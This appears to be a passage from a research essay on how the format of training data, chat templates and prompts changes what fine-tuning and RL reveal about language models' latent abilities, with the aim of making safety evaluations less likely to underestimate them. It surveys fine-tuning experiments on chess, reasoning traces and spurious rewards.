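When the gradients of two examples point the same way, learning one also helps with the other. This is unsurprising for near-duplicates. But if examples in different languages, layouts and wordings all push the weights the same way, they are probably strengthening something general. A narrow rule would have to become increasingly complicated to fit them all, until the general rule was easier to learn. Chapman offers this only as an intuition about where to look, and warns that it dangerously simplifies fine-tuning.

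Some independent evidence now supports the part about variety. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares fine-tuning GLM4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on questions in one format and in several. With the same amount of training data, mixed formats produced better results across formats than multiple-choice questions alone. More multiple-choice training improved the model on multiple-choice questions without making its knowledge easier to access in other formats, as the Bayesian argument predicts. Fine-tuning updated all the model's weights, so a weak adapter can't explain the result.

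Chapman tried to generate varied examples with elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule gives each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. If the rule is "become 1 when exactly one neighbour is 1", then 00100 turns into 01010. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model to work out the next row.
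2. Change something that had been constant in training, such as the length of the row, the symbols for the cells or the language of the task, and sample answers until the model gets one right.
3. Check that the answer contains a coherent derivation.
4. Add the successful answers to the dataset and fine-tune a new model on it.
5. Vary a different feature and see whether the new model copes better than models trained on data from other methods.

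The results were underwhelming, and Chapman could not tell whether the method was wrong or just needed a larger scale. The procedure also tests only half of the proposal, because none of its steps compares gradients. Comparing gradients requires access to the weights, and Chapman, who had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service throughout, regretted not switching to open-weight models much earlier.

After five months on the problem, Chapman had no working method for finding better formats. Chapman had originally hoped to prove past model evaluations wrong, and admits, with some relief, to not having managed it. If simple format changes often produced large gains on dangerous tasks, a motivated person looking for them might have found one, so the failure is some evidence that they don't. But it is weak evidence about how many such formats exist, because Chapman was a single researcher with limited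 access to the models.

### Familiar text and internal routes

If Chapman's explanation is right, formats closer to the pre-training text should work better. Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, is one measure of closeness. It is low when the model predicts a text well. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that, across many tasks and models, training data with lower perplexity under the base model was associated with better results after fine-tuning. Perplexity may have mattered more than similarity of topic. These are correlations across whole datasets, which differ in content as well as format.

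Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. *From Style to Facts* (2025) trained two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models on new information in several formats. Question-and-answer pairs generally worked best, and text in the style of a Wikipedia article worked significantly worse, although that style is probably among the most familiar to a language model. Whether the training format matched the test was a better predictor of performance than familiarity. Training on questions and answers also helped the models fill in blanks in Wikipedia-style text, but training on the articles did not help them answer questions. These models were learning new facts, and eliciting capabilities a model already has may work differently.

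Other researchers have studied whether models use the same internal components for different versions of a task. They search for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on the task. One common task is to complete sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden, and Kelly gave a ring to", where the answer is "Jack". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. It is therefore not safe to assume that a model uses the same components for every sensible format, even on a task this small.

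*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) contains a result that fits Chapman's French test quite well. The researchers gave a multilingual model versions of the same kind of sentence in several languages and grouped the prompts by the internal signals they produced. The prompts grouped first by sentence template and only then by language. If GPT-4o-mini works similarly, translating a tweet would disturb its processing less than changing the prompt's structure.

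There is also evidence on the other side. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompting styles in 13 models and found components whose output seems to describe the task. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, some of them produce words like "cities". The paper attributes variation in behaviour to representations that different prompting styles share. If a bad format merely activates a shared representation too weakly, a fairly small amount of fine-tuning should be able to strengthen it, and the view that Chapman attacks would be roughly right.

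These circuit studies examined how models respond to prompts. They don't establish whether two routes stay separate once someone fine-tunes the model.

### Measuring elicitation and teaching

If a change of format makes a model use a route where it lacks the ability, fine-tuning has to teach the task instead of eliciting it. Teaching should take much more information from the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) defines a quantity that estimates how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning.

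Their method treats the model's loss as a cost in bits. If the model gives the correct label a probability of ½, the label costs 1 bit, and if it gives ¼, the label costs 2. The trainer adds up the cost of each new label just before the model learns from it, and then subtracts what the same number of labels would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ\*).

Here EDL is the excess description length, n is the number of examples, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before it trains on example i, and θ\* is the final model. The first term uses only the first pass through the data, even if training continues for many epochs.

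Take 100 examples with two possible labels. In format A, the model pays 1 bit for each of the first 10 labels, then catches on and pays 0.1 bits for each of the other 90. The total is 19 bits. The finished model would pay 10 bits for 100 new labels, so the EDL is 9 bits. In format B, the model catches on only after 80 labels. It ends up just as good, but its total is 82 bits and its EDL is 72. The final scores are identical, yet the model had to absorb eight times as much information in format B. (If the labels are random, nothing in them generalizes and the expected EDL is zero, however hard the model trains.)

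According to Donoway and colleagues, elicitation and teaching also produce different patterns as the dataset grows. When fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, EDL per example falls from the start, because most of the gain comes from the first few examples. When it teaches a new ability, EDL per example can rise before it falls, as the model combines pieces that are useless separately. They report this in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

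A related result supports the view that formats converge. Teaching a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with an operator, turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed for that task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. An ability acquired in one form can evidently make a related task much easier to learn.

Elicitation can require training very few parameters or learning very little information. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of it. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to several model families, reports that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's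 maximum performance.

*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) provides similar evidence from a smaller experiment. A very small pre-trained model learned to classify sentiment once training could move it in about 0.5% as many directions as it had adjustable parameters. Two networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The networks and tasks were different, so this comparison is rough.

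These results make it harder to believe that format matters when an ability is easy to elicit. If a handful of examples can unlock the ability, an ordinary fine-tuning run has more than enough, even in an awkward format. Chapman's explanation therefore requires the format to make the ability so hard to elicit that fine-tuning has to reteach at least part of it.

Researchers could use EDL to test this on the chess data by fine-tuning the same model separately in each format, with the same games and correct moves, and scoring only the move tokens. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer because a model quickly learns fixed phrases such as "The answer is", and the early drop in loss can hide what happens to the underlying skill. The training algorithm would also have to stay the same, because EDL depends on it.

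### Whether the adapter was too small

Roger also wondered whether OpenAI's LoRA was too weak. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets. When a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, LoRA learns less efficiently, but its loss doesn't stop at a fixed minimum.

A rough calculation suggests that the adapter in the sentiment experiment probably had enough capacity. Even the smallest adapter (rank 1) for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Suppose each of Chapman's 256 labels carried 20 bits of information for the starting model, as if the model gave equal probability to a million words. The model would then have to learn at most 5,120 bits, or 0.0017 bits per adapter parameter. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters begin to fall behind full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter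 when they elicit an ability, and at 1 or more when they teach one. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its adapters, but a rank-1 adapter would have been more than enough here.

Chess is less clear because Chapman didn't report how many examples the models trained on. With an adapter of the same size, 10,000 moves at 5 bits each could supply up to 0.017 bits per parameter, which is just inside the range where elicitation starts to get worse. A rank-8 adapter would lower this to about 0.002.

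The learning rate is a more likely cause than the adapter's size. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, fine-tuned two matched models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. After the researchers tuned the rate for each method on one of the models, the gap disappeared, with LoRA at 84.4% and full fine-tuning at 84.1%. LoRA was also much more sensitive to the learning rate. In the search, its accuracy was above 86% at the lower rates but fell to 68% at the highest, while full fine-tuning never fell below 83%.

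LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often forget to change it. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some of the company's experiments, and a higher rank didn't help. Chapman's sentiment runs put the entire dataset into one batch, which could have affected the results, although this was true for all four sets of labels.

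Alderete and colleagues also compared a format in which the model wrote its verdict as a word with one in which a new output layer chose between the two classes. The results differed by less than 1 point with either training method, which the researchers could not distinguish from noise. Asking for a written reason after the verdict helped, especially with LoRA, but that adds information to the training data. Changing the format after training was sometimes much more damaging. Different spacing and quotation marks hardly affected the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but prompts in capital letters lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 23 points.

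LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change a model in different ways yet produce equal scores. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. An adapter could therefore match full fine-tuning on ordinary test questions and still generalize differently to something like the "opposite" task.

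The adapter explanation also overlaps with Chapman's. If a few thousand parameters are usually enough to elicit an ability, an adapter with millions should have been enough for move-by-move chess. If it was not, the change of format had probably turned the task from eliciting an ability into teaching one, which is roughly what Chapman claims.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

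Many learning curves have roughly the form

S(φ, n) = S∞(φ) − a(φ) n^(−k),

where S is the score after training on n examples in format φ, S∞ is the level at which the curve flattens out, and a and k determine how quickly it gets there. If Chapman simply trained the chess models too little, the two formats have the same S∞ and differ in a. With k = ½, a format with twice the a needs four times as many examples to reach the same score. The gap would be real at Chapman's budget, but it would shrink steadily as the dataset grew.

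The move-by-move models may have done worse because of poor exploration, meaning that their own proposals gave them worse training examples. If so, training every format on the same correct moves from a chess engine should close the gap, while more training on the model's own proposals might not.

If the format leads the model to use the wrong internal route, supplying correct moves should make little difference. The gap should persist well after performance in the better format has levelled off, and close only when there are enough examples to teach the model chess again through that route. Much of the gap should also disappear without that many examples if the model first rewrites the moves as one block, as GPT-4o did when it repeated the game before moving.

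| Explanation | Ten times as many examples | The same correct answers in every format | EDL per example in the worse format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training | The gap shrinks steadily | Little change | Falls from the start |
| Poor exploration | The gap may persist | The gap closes | Falls from the start, given correct answers |
| Wrong internal route | The gap persists until the model has learned the task again | Little change | Rises before it falls |

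These tests would require tuning the learning rate separately for each format, since the effects of a badly chosen rate could be mistaken for any of the three. Adding data can also hurt performance. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Llama 3 models answered factual questions best after training on only 240 examples, and often got significantly worse with more. A curve may therefore stop rising for reasons unrelated to format.

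Poor exploration can't explain the sentiment result, because every model trained on correct labels. Too little training, in the ordinary sense, can't explain it either, because the models already did well on new English tweets. The best remaining explanation is something like a wrong route, though hardly anyone would choose the labels that failed. For chess, where the worse format was a natural one, all three explanations are still possible.

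## How the layout of worked solutions changes what fine-tuning achieves

A chess model outputs a single move, but many tasks that concern evaluators need long answers, and whoever builds the training set must decide how to write them out. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can go straight from the question to the answer, as in a textbook, or it can be a reasoning trace that keeps the false starts, checks and changes of plan.

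Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, print both kinds of solution to one problem, which asks for how many integers n the expression

√[(log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3)]

is a real number. In the short solution, the model assumes that the top and bottom of the fraction must both be positive. This gives it n > 1000 and n ≤ 100, which can't both hold, so it drops one condition and answers 100. In the long one, the model works out the sign of the fraction on each interval, stops to check whether it has counted n = 100 twice, and gets the right answer, 901.

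### A gain of 40 points

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba, on 17,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The other gains were smaller, including 12.7 points on a set of olympiad problems and 8.1 on a coding benchmark.

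Alibaba released the model on 19 September 2024, according to LLM Stats' *Qwen2.5 32B Instruct*, and Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* gives the same date for a larger model in the family. By 9 January 2025 the same team had announced an earlier version of its result, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, which scored 43.3% on the AIME and had a budget of $450, according to the announcement's title. Outsiders therefore needed less than four months and very little money to find most of the gain.

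The general direction was foreseeable. OpenAI had shown with o1 that long reasoning raises scores, and two other groups published work on distilling it in late 2024. The amount of training required was harder to foresee. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the conventional view that sophisticated reasoning takes a great deal of training data, often more than 100,000 examples, and Li and colleagues call it surprising that the skill took so little training. An outside evaluator could not have run their experiment on the day of the model's release anyway, because the reasoning models it used as teachers, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, were not yet available.

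Low-rank adapters (LoRA) worked about as well as full fine-tuning. With 7,000 traces from QwQ, LoRA reached 40.0% on the AIME and full fine-tuning reached 33.3%. With 17,000, both reached 33.3%. Li and colleagues gave LoRA a learning rate ten times higher, which it usually needs. They take LoRA's performance as a sign that the model was learning a way of reasoning more than new facts, since earlier work had found LoRA weak at tasks that require a lot of new knowledge.

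They also let the untuned model try each olympiad problem several times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With somewhere between 2 and 16 attempts, it matched the fine-tuned model's single-attempt score. So the untuned model could already reach many of these answers, but not reliably.

### Training on damaged traces

To find out which part of a trace matters, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, each with a thinking part followed by a clean solution with a step-by-step explanation, and damaged them in various ways. They trained the same starting model on each version with the same settings, and tested each resulting model on four mathematics benchmarks.

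| Training data | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untuned model) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| No phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| Random digits in place of 70% of the digits | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| Random digits in place of all the digits | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All thinking steps in random order | 23.3 | 56.1 |
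| All thinking steps swapped for steps from other traces | 10.0 | 44.5 |
| No thinking steps, only the clean solution | 13.3 | 49.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the untuned average, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, which is also the figure in the paper's discussion of dataset size.)

Fine-tuning on about the same number of traces in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Corrupting 70% of the digits, which produces statements like "1+1=3", lowered it by only 4.3 points.

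The score may collapse at 100% because the correct digit is then no more common than any other. When 70% of the digits are random, a digit that should be 7 is still a 7 about 37% of the time, because 30% of the digits are untouched and a tenth of the random ones are correct by chance. Every other digit appears there only 7% of the time, so the model can go on preferring the correct one. Once all the digits are random, the best way to lower the loss is to write random numbers.

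For the structural changes, the team had another language model divide the thinking part into steps, starting a new step wherever QwQ backtracked, checked its work or changed direction. They left the clean solution unchanged. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its answers with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider. After training on steps from other traces, it sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

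Of these changes, shuffling the thinking part comes closest to changing only the format, because it keeps every word. It removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. But no evaluator would shuffle the thinking part of their training examples, so the deletion result matters more in practice.

Removing the thinking steps leaves correct, explained solutions to hard problems, a dataset that a careful evaluator could easily have chosen. The model trained on it scored 17 points below the one trained on whole traces and almost 5 points below the model with no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tried the ordinary short solutions that come with a public dataset, and the average was even lower, at 43.8. An evaluator who saw either result could reasonably have concluded that fine-tuning would not improve the model and reported the untuned score as its best.

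The layout of the training examples matters partly because it changes how much the model writes before it answers. The untuned model wrote an average of 825 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,088 after training on whole traces and 620 after training on clean solutions. The layout therefore changed how much computation the model did at test time, which could not happen in Chapman's chess experiment, where the model had to move at once. Length alone doesn't explain the results, though, because the model trained on shuffled steps wrote 18,054 tokens per problem and did much worse than the one trained on intact traces.

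Deleting the steps also removes information, such as which approaches failed and how QwQ detected the failures, so the comparison can't strictly isolate the effect of format. But it does show that two datasets with the same problems and correct answers can lead an evaluator to opposite conclusions about fine-tuning.

### How much 30 problems can tell

The AIME scores are imprecise because the 2024 contest has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 0.8 points on the four-benchmark average. The headline gain is from 5 problems solved to 17. If the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/30), the two scores have standard errors of about 7 and 9 points. The 40-point difference is then about 3.5 times its own standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance, although the true gain could easily be 25 or 55 points.

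The smaller AIME differences are much weaker evidence. The model trained on correct traces solved three more problems than the one trained on wrong traces, and the model trained on clean solutions, with the thinking steps deleted, solved one fewer than the untuned model. The larger benchmarks give better evidence about deletion. Of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the model trained on clean solutions solved 28 fewer than the untuned model and 50 fewer than the model trained on whole traces.

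Even the untuned model's baseline score is uncertain. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 26.7% instead of 16.7% for the same model on the same 30 problems.

### A thousand examples or fewer

Muennighoff and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 traces from a Gemini reasoning model, and its AIME score rose to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when they also kept it from finishing too early by deleting its end-of-thinking marker and adding the word "Wait". Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. By their grading, only 53.6% of the traces had correct answers, which fits Li and colleagues' result with traces that had wrong answers. They credit the ability itself to pre-training, as *Continually self-improving AI* does.

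The choice of examples still seemed to matter a lot. The team picked the 1,000 problems for difficulty, variety and quality. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 traces picked for variety alone, from the same teacher and in the same layout, scored 26.7%, the same as the untuned model. So a reflective layout doesn't guarantee a gain, at least on this small test.

Ye and colleagues' model scored 57.1% on the AIME after fine-tuning on only 817 examples, whereas earlier supervised models, some trained on a hundred times as much data, had reached 6.5%. They propose that the number of examples needed to elicit reasoning depends on how much the model learned in pre-training and how well the examples demonstrate using it, rather than on the task's difficulty. Their dataset was small but took a lot of work to make, because they filtered it from tens of millions of problems, partly by running R1 and other strong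 models to see which problems those models failed.

The smallest successful dataset had 20 traces. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) reports that the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, after fine-tuning on these traces, scored 17.1% on 256 hard contest problems, averaged over 64 attempts at each. A mathematics model more than twice its size, without reasoning training, scored 11.7%. The same method failed on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, so a model may need to be fairly capable before a few examples can elicit reasoning.

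### Was it the layout or the teacher?

In most of these experiments, the traces came from a model that was much better at mathematics than the one being trained. Researchers call this distillation, and it makes the results harder to interpret because the student might have gained from the layout of the traces or learned some of the teacher's mathematics.

Du and colleagues tried to get the same effect without a reasoning model. They asked volunteers who had all competed in mathematics contests to write detailed solutions to 50 problems. When these solutions didn't produce the effect, the volunteers added headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach", then simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. Fine-tuning on each of the four versions produced scores between 3.9% and 5.5%, compared with 19.3% for QwQ's solutions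 to the same 50 problems.

Prompting an ordinary Qwen model to write reflective solutions didn't work much better. Du and colleagues collected thousands of these solutions and had the model insert extra checks and failed attempts, but scores after fine-tuning stayed between 11% and 12.4%. Fine-tuning on QwQ's traces still scored 21.2% when the traces had wrong answers and 18.7% when they lacked their usual "but wait" phrases.

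QwQ's traces probably taught the student little mathematics, since there were only 50 and the wrong ones worked as well as the right ones. But the visible layout can't fully explain the gain either, because the volunteers copied it and their solutions didn't produce the same gain. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' varied styles made their solutions harder to learn from. Whatever the reason, an evaluator could copy every obvious feature of a successful format and still miss the gain.

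Fine-tuning on long traces may not require a strong teacher. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes BOLT, a method that uses a few examples in the prompt to get an ordinary model to write long traces. The trainer fine-tunes on those traces and then continues with online training, using a reward model that gives higher scores to good final answers. BOLT produced strong gains in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Du and colleagues tried similar prompting and fine-tuning without success, so the online training may explain BOLT's gains.

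Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate a teacher model's way of reasoning from its knowledge. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 256 attempts at each of 7,500 problems and discarded the problems it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%.

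When both models had many attempts at each problem, however, the untuned model overtook the fine-tuned one. With 256 attempts, a model is almost certain to solve a problem that it gets right only 2% of the time. Fine-tuning made the model more reliable on moderately easy problems but stopped it from solving some hard ones. The untuned model solved 18 of the test problems between one and four times in 256 attempts, and the fine-tuned model never solved 7 of those 18.

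A similar model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 of R1's answers did better than the untuned model, no matter how many attempts each was given. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) attributes the same kind of gain to new reasoning patterns. Kim and colleagues' own dataset had at most 30,000 answers, so the amount of training could also explain the difference.

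If Kim and colleagues are right, the danger of a better layout depends on the task. An attacker who can easily check whether an exploit works may get as much from repeated attempts with the untuned model as from the fine-tuned one. Someone following a laboratory protocol can't check it as easily, so a model that is more likely to be right the first time helps them much more.

### Follow-ups in 2026

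The strongest recent support for Li and colleagues comes from *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than several of the student models trained on its solutions, wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. Of these solutions, 22,222 were correct and 25,778 were incorrect. Across several model families, training on the incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the gain in mathematics. A four-billion-parameter student improved by 21.5 points on the problems for which it had seen only incorrect solutions, compared with 23.3 points for a student trained on correct ones.

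Yu and colleagues also restricted the training set to a few hundred problems that the student could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Fine-tuning on these helped about as much as fine-tuning on 3,000 random problems, which is hard to explain if the student was mainly learning new mathematics. But most of the students were base models, so some of the gain may only make up for a weak baseline.

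The choice of loss also complicates comparisons of layouts. The usual loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, but some researchers use −p instead. In these experiments, −p worked better on short solutions, which averaged 426 tokens, and much worse on traces averaging 9,062. The gradient of −log p is 1/p times that of −p, so it gives more weight to tokens with low p. Long traces have many such tokens where the reasoning changes direction. An evaluator who chose −p because it worked better on short solutions, then used it on long ones, could wrongly conclude that the long layout was worse.

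A different team (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* that training on two sets of long traces gave very different results. They collected solutions to the same set of roughly 500,000 problems from a later version of R1 and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct answers. The two teachers perform about equally well. Yet Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on R1's traces and 50.5% after training on gpt-oss's. Three Qwen models also did better with gpt-oss's traces, by about 5 points.

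This experiment includes the learning curves that Chapman's lacked. The researchers kept training two of the Qwen models until their scores stopped rising, and the difference remained. The better traces seemed less familiar to the students, with a training loss of about 0.6, compared with between 0.2 and 0.3 for R1's traces. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that low-perplexity training data tend to work better.

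Li, Xi and colleagues blame the way R1 explores. About a third of its steps propose a new approach, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss, and it often proposes several in a row without following any of them through. The student models learned the same pattern. Randomly deleting 10% of the steps did little harm to R1's traces and occasionally improved the results, but it did more harm to gpt-oss's traces. The earlier conclusion that deletion ruins a trace therefore depends on how many of its steps were useful.

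They also removed the half of R1's traces with the most branching phrases, which raised one model's average from 57.4% to 59.6%. Keeping only that half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces also lowered the average, so the benefit did not come from shorter examples. But the same model scored 62.7% with gpt-oss's traces, so excessive branching explains less than half of the difference. An evaluator who had fine-tuned Llama on R1's traces would have missed 21 points, even with a strong teacher, verified answers and plenty of reflection in the examples.

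## When the gain only corrects a badly formatted baseline

A model can score higher after fine-tuning without having learned anything about the task. Suppose the evaluator in the protocol example first tests the untuned model in format B, where the expected answer is the number of the faulty step. The model spots the overheated annealing step and answers "Annealing", but her grading script accepts only "2". After fine-tuning, the model knows no more biology but answers "2", so its score jumps.

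Many published gains may come partly from correcting a badly formatted baseline. In such cases, the test format hid what the untuned model could do, and fine-tuning mostly taught it the format, so the gain isn't a new ability. It is still an elicitation gap for anyone who relied on the first score, and an especially easy one to close, because an outsider might only need to write a better prompt.

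### Chat templates before and during reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave Qwen2.5-Math base models the same questions in four ways. DeepSeek's R1 template describes a conversation with an assistant that reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. Qwen's own template uses chat markers and a system message asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before any further training.

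| How the model received the question | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| In the R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| In Qwen's template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| On its own, with no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The bare question worked much better here than a prompt with solved examples, which is a standard way to help a base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pre-trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the format closest to their training data. Base models from the Llama and DeepSeek families, by contrast, were more likely to answer a question, instead of just continuing the text, when it came in the R1 template. An evaluator therefore can't rely on one template for every model.

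Liu and colleagues then used RL to train the smaller Qwen model with each of the two templates and with no template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached about 40%, so the gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and 7 with no template. They write that templates can "destruct" an ability before RL rebuilds it.

This is good evidence for step 4, the assumption that other formats would do about as well after fine-tuning, because the formats started 25 points apart and ended close together. But the condition about training questions matters. Training on too narrow a set of questions led to a lower plateau with the R1 template, while training on easy grade-school problems with Qwen's template nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests and gave that template's best result. An evaluator who used the R1 template with only a narrow dataset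 would have underestimated the model even after training it until its score stopped rising.

A bad template could also cause the exploration problem that Roger raised, in which a model produces too few good answers to learn from. The problem would be worst for a model that starts near zero, as the larger Qwen model did in the R1 template.

### Rewards that carry no information

If RL on these models mostly repairs a bad format, it might work even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers that matched a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding each answer with 50% probability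 regardless of its content raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding any answer with a boxed result, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did this in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and only 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half the gain. They found that other habits mattered too, and that rewarding the model just for not repeating itself also improved its score.

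It is less obvious how a coin flip can strengthen a habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and favours those with above-average rewards. If the rewards are random, these pushes cancel out on average. But GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can move from its starting value p in one round. With a limit of 20%, the range is

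0.8p to 1.2p.

When rewards are random, clipping, on balance, pushes back probabilities that leave this range. If a token starts at 0.5, clipping pushes it back when it falls below 0.4 or rises above 0.6. If a token starts at 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping never pushes that token back down, so tokens that were already likely tend to become likelier. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards produced no meaningful improvement on average, though individual runs varied a lot.

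The same rewards usually failed on Llama and OLMo models, which lacked Qwen's useful coding habit. Shao and colleagues state in the 2026 revision of their paper that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their capability.

A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untuned Qwen model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. With a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before each question, the Qwen model scored 68.8%. The researchers don't claim that any random text would do this, and nobody has a good explanation for why this text did.

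### Splitting a gain into two parts

These results make it possible to estimate how much of a gain required training. Let S₀ be the untuned model's reported score, S_prompt its score with a better prompt and S_tuned the score after fine-tuning. Then

S_tuned − S₀ = (S_prompt − S₀) + (S_tuned − S_prompt).

A prompt can recover part of the gain, and fine-tuning adds the rest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, the baseline score S₀ is 49.4% and the fine-tuned score S_tuned is 78.5%. The total gain is 29.1 points, but how it splits between the two parts depends on which prompt the evaluator tries.

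| Prompt for the untuned model | Score | Recovered by the prompt | Left for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 0.0 | 29.1 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 6.4 | 22.7 |
| A prompt from another RL project | 63.2% | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| The question alone, with no template | 72.2% | 22.8 | 6.3 |

The last score comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, and the others come from Shao and colleagues. The two teams may have used slightly different test settings, so the last row is approximate. But with Qwen's template, Wu and colleagues measured 50.6%, close to the 49.4% in the first row, so any difference in settings probably had little effect.

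By this estimate, almost four-fifths of the gain required no change to the model's weights. Training with random rewards took the model to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% it could reach without training. Wu and colleagues conclude that this model's apparent RL gains largely reflect adaptation to the template.

The subtraction could still give fine-tuning too little credit. A better prompt might also help the fine-tuned model, in which case S_tuned is too low. Shao and colleagues have some evidence against this. They repeated the RL training with different prompts, and the runs that used the first three prompts in the table converged to similar scores, although they had started up to 14 points apart. Better prompts evidently didn't add a fixed number of points that remained after training.

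The two parts matter separately to a safety evaluator because different people can obtain them. Anyone who can send text to the model can get the first part, so the elicitation gap G(C) is already about 23 points when C is close to zero. Only someone with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service can get the second. Testing only the untuned model with the developer's default prompt misses both parts, while the score of a well fine-tuned model includes both, even if the evaluator misinterprets where the improvement came from.

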